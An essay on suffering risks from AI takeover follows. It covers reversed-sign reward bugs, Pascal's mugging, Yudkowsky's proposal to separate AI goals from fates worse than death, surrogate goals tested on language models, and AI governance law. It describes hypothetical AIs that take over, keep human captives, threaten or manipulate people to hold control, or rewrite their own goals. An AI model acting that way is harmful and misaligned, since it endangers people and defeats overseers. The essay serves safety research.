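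| Project | Deaths prevented, on average | People spared torment, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Halve the chance of a takeover | 820 million | 0.025 |
| Make torment ten times rarer after a takeover | None | 0.045 |

The second project is better only if one captive's torment is as bad as about 41 billion deaths, five times the world's population.

A developer could check for a reversed sign with a few weeks of engineering work, while nobody knows how to halve the chance of a takeover. Safeguards that take so little work may be worth having even if tormented survivors are a minor part of the problem. People who think that nothing can outweigh extreme agony also have no reason to accept the arithmetic.

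Greenblatt's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* gives a more general reason not to change course, which is that moderate disagreements about the death toll shouldn't alter people's actions much. On typical views, he thinks, it makes little difference whether a takeover would kill 25 or 90 per cent of people on average, or whether the chance of literal extinction is 10 or 90 per cent. This is plausible, since a takeover would be a disaster at any of these numbers. But his point concerns deaths, so it gives less guidance when one plan would leave more survivors than another while putting them at greater risk of torment.

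### Is this Pascal's mugging?

Suppose a stranger says he has magic powers and will save 10³⁰ people from torture if you give him your wallet. You think there is one chance in 10²⁰ that he is telling the truth. On average, giving him your wallet would still save ten billion people, so if you always follow expected value, you have to hand it over. If you hesitate, he can name a bigger number. Philosophers call this Pascal's mugging, after Blaise Pascal's argument that even a small chance of infinite reward in heaven makes it rational to believe in God.

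Someone could dismiss the fear of tormented survivors in the same way. Nobody can show that the outcome is likely, but anyone can make it sound more important by imagining that the torture lasts longer.

One reply is that the probability may not be so small. With different guesses, the invented chain gave probabilities from 1 in 2 million to 1 in 200, and people wear seat belts on journeys where the chance of a fatal crash is lower than either. Invented numbers can't establish the real probability, but there is more evidence here than the mugger's word. The reversed reward at OpenAI in 2019, for instance, was a real error, although it harmed nobody.

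Althaus and Gloor also argue that a terrible outcome becomes more likely when there are many ways it could happen. If there were ten independent routes to it, each with a probability of 1 per cent, the chance of at least one occurring would be nearly 10 per cent. Psychologists have found that people tend to underestimate such combined chances. But ten routes with a probability of one in a billion each add up to only one in 100 million, so the argument supports giving the risk more weight only if some of the routes are reasonably likely on their own.

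Ignoring all small probabilities causes trouble too, because the result depends on how finely the risks are divided. A person who ignored every risk below 1 in a million would take a 1 in 20,000 chance of torment seriously. But if that risk were split into 100 equally likely scenarios, each would have a 1 in 2 million chance, and the person would ignore them all.

Some philosophers think it is reasonable to give the worst outcomes extra weight, and *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* discusses theories that permit this. One simple rule squares the probability of avoiding the worst outcome, so a 1 in 20,000 chance of that outcome counts as roughly 1 in 10,000. Moderate caution might therefore double the importance of tormented survivors, but it wouldn't multiply it by a million.

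The mugging objection also applies to some arguments for preventing extinction. If a donation lowers the risk of extinction by one in a billion and the future would contain 10¹⁶ lives, the donor saves ten million lives on average. Anyone who distrusts that calculation should also distrust the similar one about captives, and vice versa. If the chance of a takeover is anywhere near 20 per cent, the danger to people alive today is still a reason to prevent extinction, because it doesn't depend on tiny probabilities.

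For people who are unsure about their values, Althaus and Gloor suggest a "moral parliament", in which each moral view gets votes according to how plausible it seems. Someone who gave suffering-focused ethics a tenth of the votes might devote about a tenth of their effort to s-risks, and only part of that would go towards protecting human captives.

### Where the two aims conflict

Work on alignment could make extinction less likely but torment more likely. An AI whose goals have nothing to do with people has few reasons to keep anyone alive, while an AI with nearly human values might produce a near miss. The danger could therefore rise before it falls, as in this table of invented numbers:

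| Progress on alignment | Chance of extinction | Chance of a terrible near miss |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 60% | 0.01% |
| Partial | 40% | 0.11% |
| Nearly complete | 5% | 0.01% |

Going from little progress to partial progress lowers the chance of extinction by 20 percentage points and raises the chance of a near miss by 0.1 percentage points. This is worthwhile unless the near miss is more than 200 times as bad as extinction. On most moral views, keeping a few people captive would not reach that threshold, but a reversed goal carried out across a galaxy might.

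Nobody knows whether the danger is greatest when alignment partly succeeds, or how great it would be then. Companies would probably go on building AIs even if alignment work stopped, so it would be better to finish that work and add safeguards against the particular errors that turn a good goal into a terrible one.

Blackmail creates a similar problem. *AI Doomers Should Raise Hell*, a forum essay on s-risks, points out that a misaligned AI could threaten people to extract concessions from an AI that wanted to protect them. It concludes that aligning just one AI would "in a sense" be a net negative, because this would give other AIs a reason to torture humans. That conclusion goes too far, because a powerful protector could also defend people and refuse to give in. But the essay is right that caring about somebody gives others a way to put pressure on you.

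A third conflict concerns messages to future AIs. James Miller, the economist behind the puzzle about π, and three co-authors wrote an open letter to a future superintelligence. They expected it to find the letter before it could destroy humanity. Many of their reasons for sparing people resemble Turchin's, such as the chance that people will turn out to be useful or that the AI is in a simulation. They also argue that other AIs might trust it less if it killed people and took their property, and that it might be mistaken about its own goals. For example, it might have deleted a goal from its memory so that nobody could use that goal to blackmail it.

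One reader had a "disturbing feeling" that the letter traded the risk of extinction for the risk of suffering, since its arguments might not encourage an AI to give people lives worth living, but wasn't confident that the letter would change either risk. Another reader, playing the part of the AI, said it would keep people "in some form" until it was sure they were of no use.

A hostile reply to the letter, written to argue the AI's side, illustrates the first reader's worry. The reply argues that just as people can conserve three-toed sloths without supporting a billion of them, an AI could get every benefit the letter promises from a few thousand humans in a space habitat. If they caused trouble, the AI could put sedatives in the air or switch off their life support. The reply is a provocation, but several of the letter's arguments apply to a small captive population at least as well as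 to a free one.

An appeal that specified how people should live would be safer. Matolcsi's offer of planets does this by promising the full reward only for humans whom the AI leaves free. Either way, such writing probably has a tiny effect. One commenter thought there was a slim chance that it would influence an AI during training, and another objected that a superintelligence would already know every argument in the letter.

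### Keeping hell out of an AI's goals

In Arbital's *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, Yudkowsky proposes that developers design an AI so that no single simple error could turn it into one that would produce a fate worse than death.

An AI that maximises a complete description of human values, *V*, fails this test, because reversing one sign would make it minimise *V*. A blackmailer could also use the description to identify the outcome that the AI would try hardest to avoid.

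Yudkowsky first considers giving the AI a decoy. Its goal becomes

*U* = *V* + *W*,

where *W* says that the worst thing that could possibly happen is for somebody to write a certain meaningless string of characters on a piece of paper. If a cosmic ray reversed the sign of *U*, the AI would fill the universe with pieces of paper. Everyone would die, but the AI would have no reason to torment anybody. A blackmailer would likewise threaten to write the string and leave people alone.

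Yudkowsky thinks this patch would fail. An intelligent AI would notice that nobody would bother to write the string if the AI didn't care about it, so the easiest way to prevent the terrible event would be to leave *W* out of its next version. He suggests *W* could instead refer to something harmless that would happen now and then anyway. Developers would also have to set *W*'s weight carefully, so that the AI didn't neglect everything else to prevent that event.

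People in forum discussions have pointed out another weakness in the decoy. It protects only against an error that reverses the whole of *U*. If an error reversed only *V*, the AI would maximise −*V* + *W*, and it would torment people while avoiding the string.

However, not every reversed sign leads to torment. A participant in one of these discussions compared an AI to a website that sorts comments by score. If a programmer reverses the sorting order, the worst comments appear at the top. But if the programmer reverses the effect of an upvote, the site puts comments with no votes at the top, which is useless but harmless. Many errors in an AI might similarly make it stop working or pursue something unrelated to people.

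Yudkowsky's preferred solution is to have an early AI carry out limited tasks and avoid any side effects its operators hadn't approved, without giving it a full description of human values. The people who rated outcomes for it would label both death and fates worse than death "bad". Even if the AI's goal were then reversed, it would have no information about which bad outcomes were worse than death.

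OpenAI's 2019 bug shows why the labels matter. If raters had given every unacceptable passage the same rating instead of singling out sexually explicit text, the reversed model would have been less likely to favor one kind of unacceptable text over another.

According to Yudkowsky, developers can stay further from building an AI that keeps people in torment than from building one that causes extinction. Any AI powerful enough to save the world is close to one that could destroy it, but an AI would need a much more specific goal to keep people in torment.

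One commenter replied that an AI that couldn't tell death from worse fates would make bad decisions about both. It might refuse to help a person in agony who was begging to die, and it would have no preference between killing people and tormenting them. Another commenter doubted that an AI could learn what people value without also learning what they dread, because to learn that somebody values being free of pain, it has to compare that state with being in pain.

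This second problem has become harder to avoid since Yudkowsky last edited the article in 2017. Language models now learn from enormous amounts of human writing, including detailed descriptions of torture and hell. Developers might still keep this information out of a model's goals, but they can't easily keep it out of what the model knows. Separation also doesn't prevent an AI from harming people for practical reasons, since it can run painful experiments without knowing what people would consider the worst possible fate.

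### Giving threats another target

A surrogate goal is a decoy meant specifically for threats. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements* traces the idea to unpublished 2016 work by Caspar Oesterheld, who studies how AIs might cooperate. Tobias Baumann named it in 2017.

In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Baumann imagines that Alice is afraid of dying and that Bob might threaten to kill her unless she pays him. Alice changes her goals so that she also dreads the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 centimetres across. Bob can now threaten to make the sphere instead, and Alice might still pay him. But if she refuses and Bob carries out this threat, he will make the sphere and she will still be alive.

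In the hostage case, whoever cares about the captives, such as a kind AI, needs the surrogate goal. If the AI were as averse to the creation of platinum spheres as to the torture of humans, a blackmailer could threaten to make spheres and would not need hostages.

A surrogate goal works only under several conditions. The surrogate has to be rare, or Alice will waste her time on ordinary objects. Bob must not be able to threaten both goals with one act. Baumann suggests letting the harm grow with the size of the sphere, so that Bob can make a bigger threat by making a bigger sphere instead of adding a death threat. Bob must also believe that Alice really cares about the sphere. Threatening to make the sphere should be about as attractive to him as threatening her life. If it were much easier, people would threaten her more often, and if it were harder, Bob might punish her for making the change.

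Some of these conditions conflict, as Baumann explains in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*. People usually judge what others care about by watching what they do. Alice avoids danger every day, so Bob can see that she wants to live. If her surrogate goal never affects her behaviour, he has no such evidence for it. To convince him, she could spend money on preventing spheres, but then the goal costs her money even when nobody threatens her. Bob may also know something that Alice doesn't, such as that platinum is unusually expensive for him, and so threaten her life instead. Baumann hopes that people could build advanced AIs whose goals others can inspect, which would solve the first problem but not the second.

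Yudkowsky objects that an AI might also want to delete its surrogate goal or add a second one to protect the first. Baumann thinks a firm commitment to keep the goal might solve this problem, though he admits it isn't clear how to build one.

In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) tested the idea on language models, using 101 scenarios created with GPT-4's help. In one, a fraudulent company threatens to spend money spreading damaging rumours about a restaurant owner unless he pays for a listing in its directory. In the surrogate version, it threatens to burn the same amount of its own money instead. The researchers wanted the model to give in to the harmless threat just as often as to the real one.

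Explaining surrogate goals to the model in a single prompt worked badly, but splitting the task into three prompts worked much better. The model first checked whether the scenario contained a surrogate threat, then rewrote it as an ordinary threat, and finally made a decision in response to a prompt that didn't mention surrogate goals. The researchers separated the steps because a model might be less likely to give in if it could tell the threat was harmless. Further training on example answers produced a slightly closer match than the three prompts did.

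The team also checked for side effects with 1,216 scenarios in which money might burn but nobody was making a threat. The models with further training changed their behaviour by about 9 percentage points, compared with at most 1 to 5 for the three-prompt method, so the team favours that method overall.

These results come from old models, such as GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Opus, and the models could only give in or refuse. In early trials, even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones, so the team had to add instructions against doing so. The experiment also tested only how the target responds, not whether someone making threats would choose the harmless surrogate threat. In the version that Oesterheld and colleagues tested, the threatener has no reason to prefer the surrogate, because both threats work equally well. They suggest making the agent a little less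 likely to give in to the original threat, but that would change its behaviour towards threateners who had never heard of the surrogate.

Surrogate goals would help human captives only against threats, not if an AI kept them for research or because of a distorted goal. They also require somebody powerful who cares about humans and has adopted the surrogate. If a single misaligned AI controlled everything within reach, anyone like that would have to be far away, such as the aliens Soares and Matolcsi discuss, and people on Earth can't install a surrogate goal in them.

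### Would fear of hell persuade people?

*AI Doomers Should Raise Hell* argues that the prospect of suffering would move powerful people more than the prospect of extinction does. It says leaders have lived with warnings of nuclear war for decades and tend to see the power to destroy the world as something to acquire before their rivals do. They would find it harder to want an AI that kept their children in pain. The essay also suggests that some ageing leaders favour fast AI progress because they hope it will let them live for ever, and that a chance of endless suffering would make this gamble much less attractive.

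The evidence that fear of hell can change behaviour is mostly historical. Medieval nobles paid for cathedrals and monasteries, and risked their lives on crusades, to escape damnation. But the crusades also suggest that this fear doesn't necessarily lead to restraint. A frightened leader might just as easily decide to build a loyal superintelligence before an enemy could build a cruel one.

One commenter doubted that warnings fail because "you and all your children and grandchildren might die" sounds too mild, and added that s-risks are more speculative than extinction and that comparisons with hell would make them easier to dismiss as religion. The essay's author replied that a religious tone might help with the Trump administration. Another participant said that fear of extinction seems to motivate many climate activists, and the author replied that Republicans detest that movement. Participants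 also noted that the public worries about AI's water use, which is measurable today. None of them had tested any message on an audience, though a survey experiment could easily do this.

Even if the message worked, it could hurt some people who heard it. One reader of the open letter to a superintelligence wrote that anxiety about AI had put them in hospital. The essay concedes that suffering risks are less likely than extinction, and honest campaigners would have to say this as clearly as they described the torment.

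### Suffering in AI governance

Some recent proposals would make suffering an explicit concern of AI policy. In *The Moral Blind Spot in AI Governance*, Leighton and Veldran (2026) say that policymakers have largely overlooked the intense, large-scale suffering that AI could cause. They divide the danger into human misuse of AI, uncontrolled AI with misaligned goals, and uncontrolled AI that faithfully follows flawed human values. The second category includes AIs that exploit people as resources or hurt them to make them obey, so it covers several of the reasons an AI might keep captives. Leighton and Veldran particularly emphasise the third category. For example, an AI that shared most people's present attitude to farm animals might expand factory farming.

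They ask governments and developers to prioritize preventing suffering, assess how AI systems affect it, keep humans in responsible control, and cooperate internationally. These aims are sensible, but they don't specify what an assessor should look for in a particular model. *AI Doomers Should Raise Hell* proposes a more specific test, which an AI would fail as soon as it made threats or manipulated people's emotions to keep control. Regulators could then act without first agreeing on the probability of extinction. The test might catch an AI that was learning to coerce people, but it wouldn't catch one whose goals were about to be reversed by accident.

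The Center for Reducing Suffering, a research organisation, suggests in *The Case for Suffering-Focused AI Governance* that people examine existing policies before inventing new ones. Governments already have reasons to evaluate models and restrict dangerous uses, and the Center would ask whether these policies also reduce suffering and, if not, how to change them. Jonathan Leighton, who runs the Organisation for the Prevention of Intense Suffering, recognises in *Governing to prevent the worst suffering* that the subject can be hard to raise. He asks how to talk about compassion in a security briefing "without getting laughed out of the building".

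Existing laws take limited account of suffering. California's 2025 frontier AI law defines catastrophic risk mainly by the number of people killed or seriously injured (more than 50) or the property damage (more than a billion dollars) in a single incident. The incident must also be of a certain kind, such as a model escaping its developer's control. Torturing a hundred people could count as serious injury, but the definition doesn't depend on whether the torture lasts a day or a million years. The European Union's 2024 AI Act is broader because its definition of systemic risk includes harm to fundamental rights, which under EU law include freedom from torture.

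An AI takeover that killed billions would exceed any of these thresholds whatever happened to the survivors, so developers already have a legal reason to guard against it. Adding the length and severity of suffering to the definition would mainly affect the details of their safety work. Developers might then have to report whether a single error could reverse a model's goals, and whether its training taught it to treat some outcomes as worse than death.
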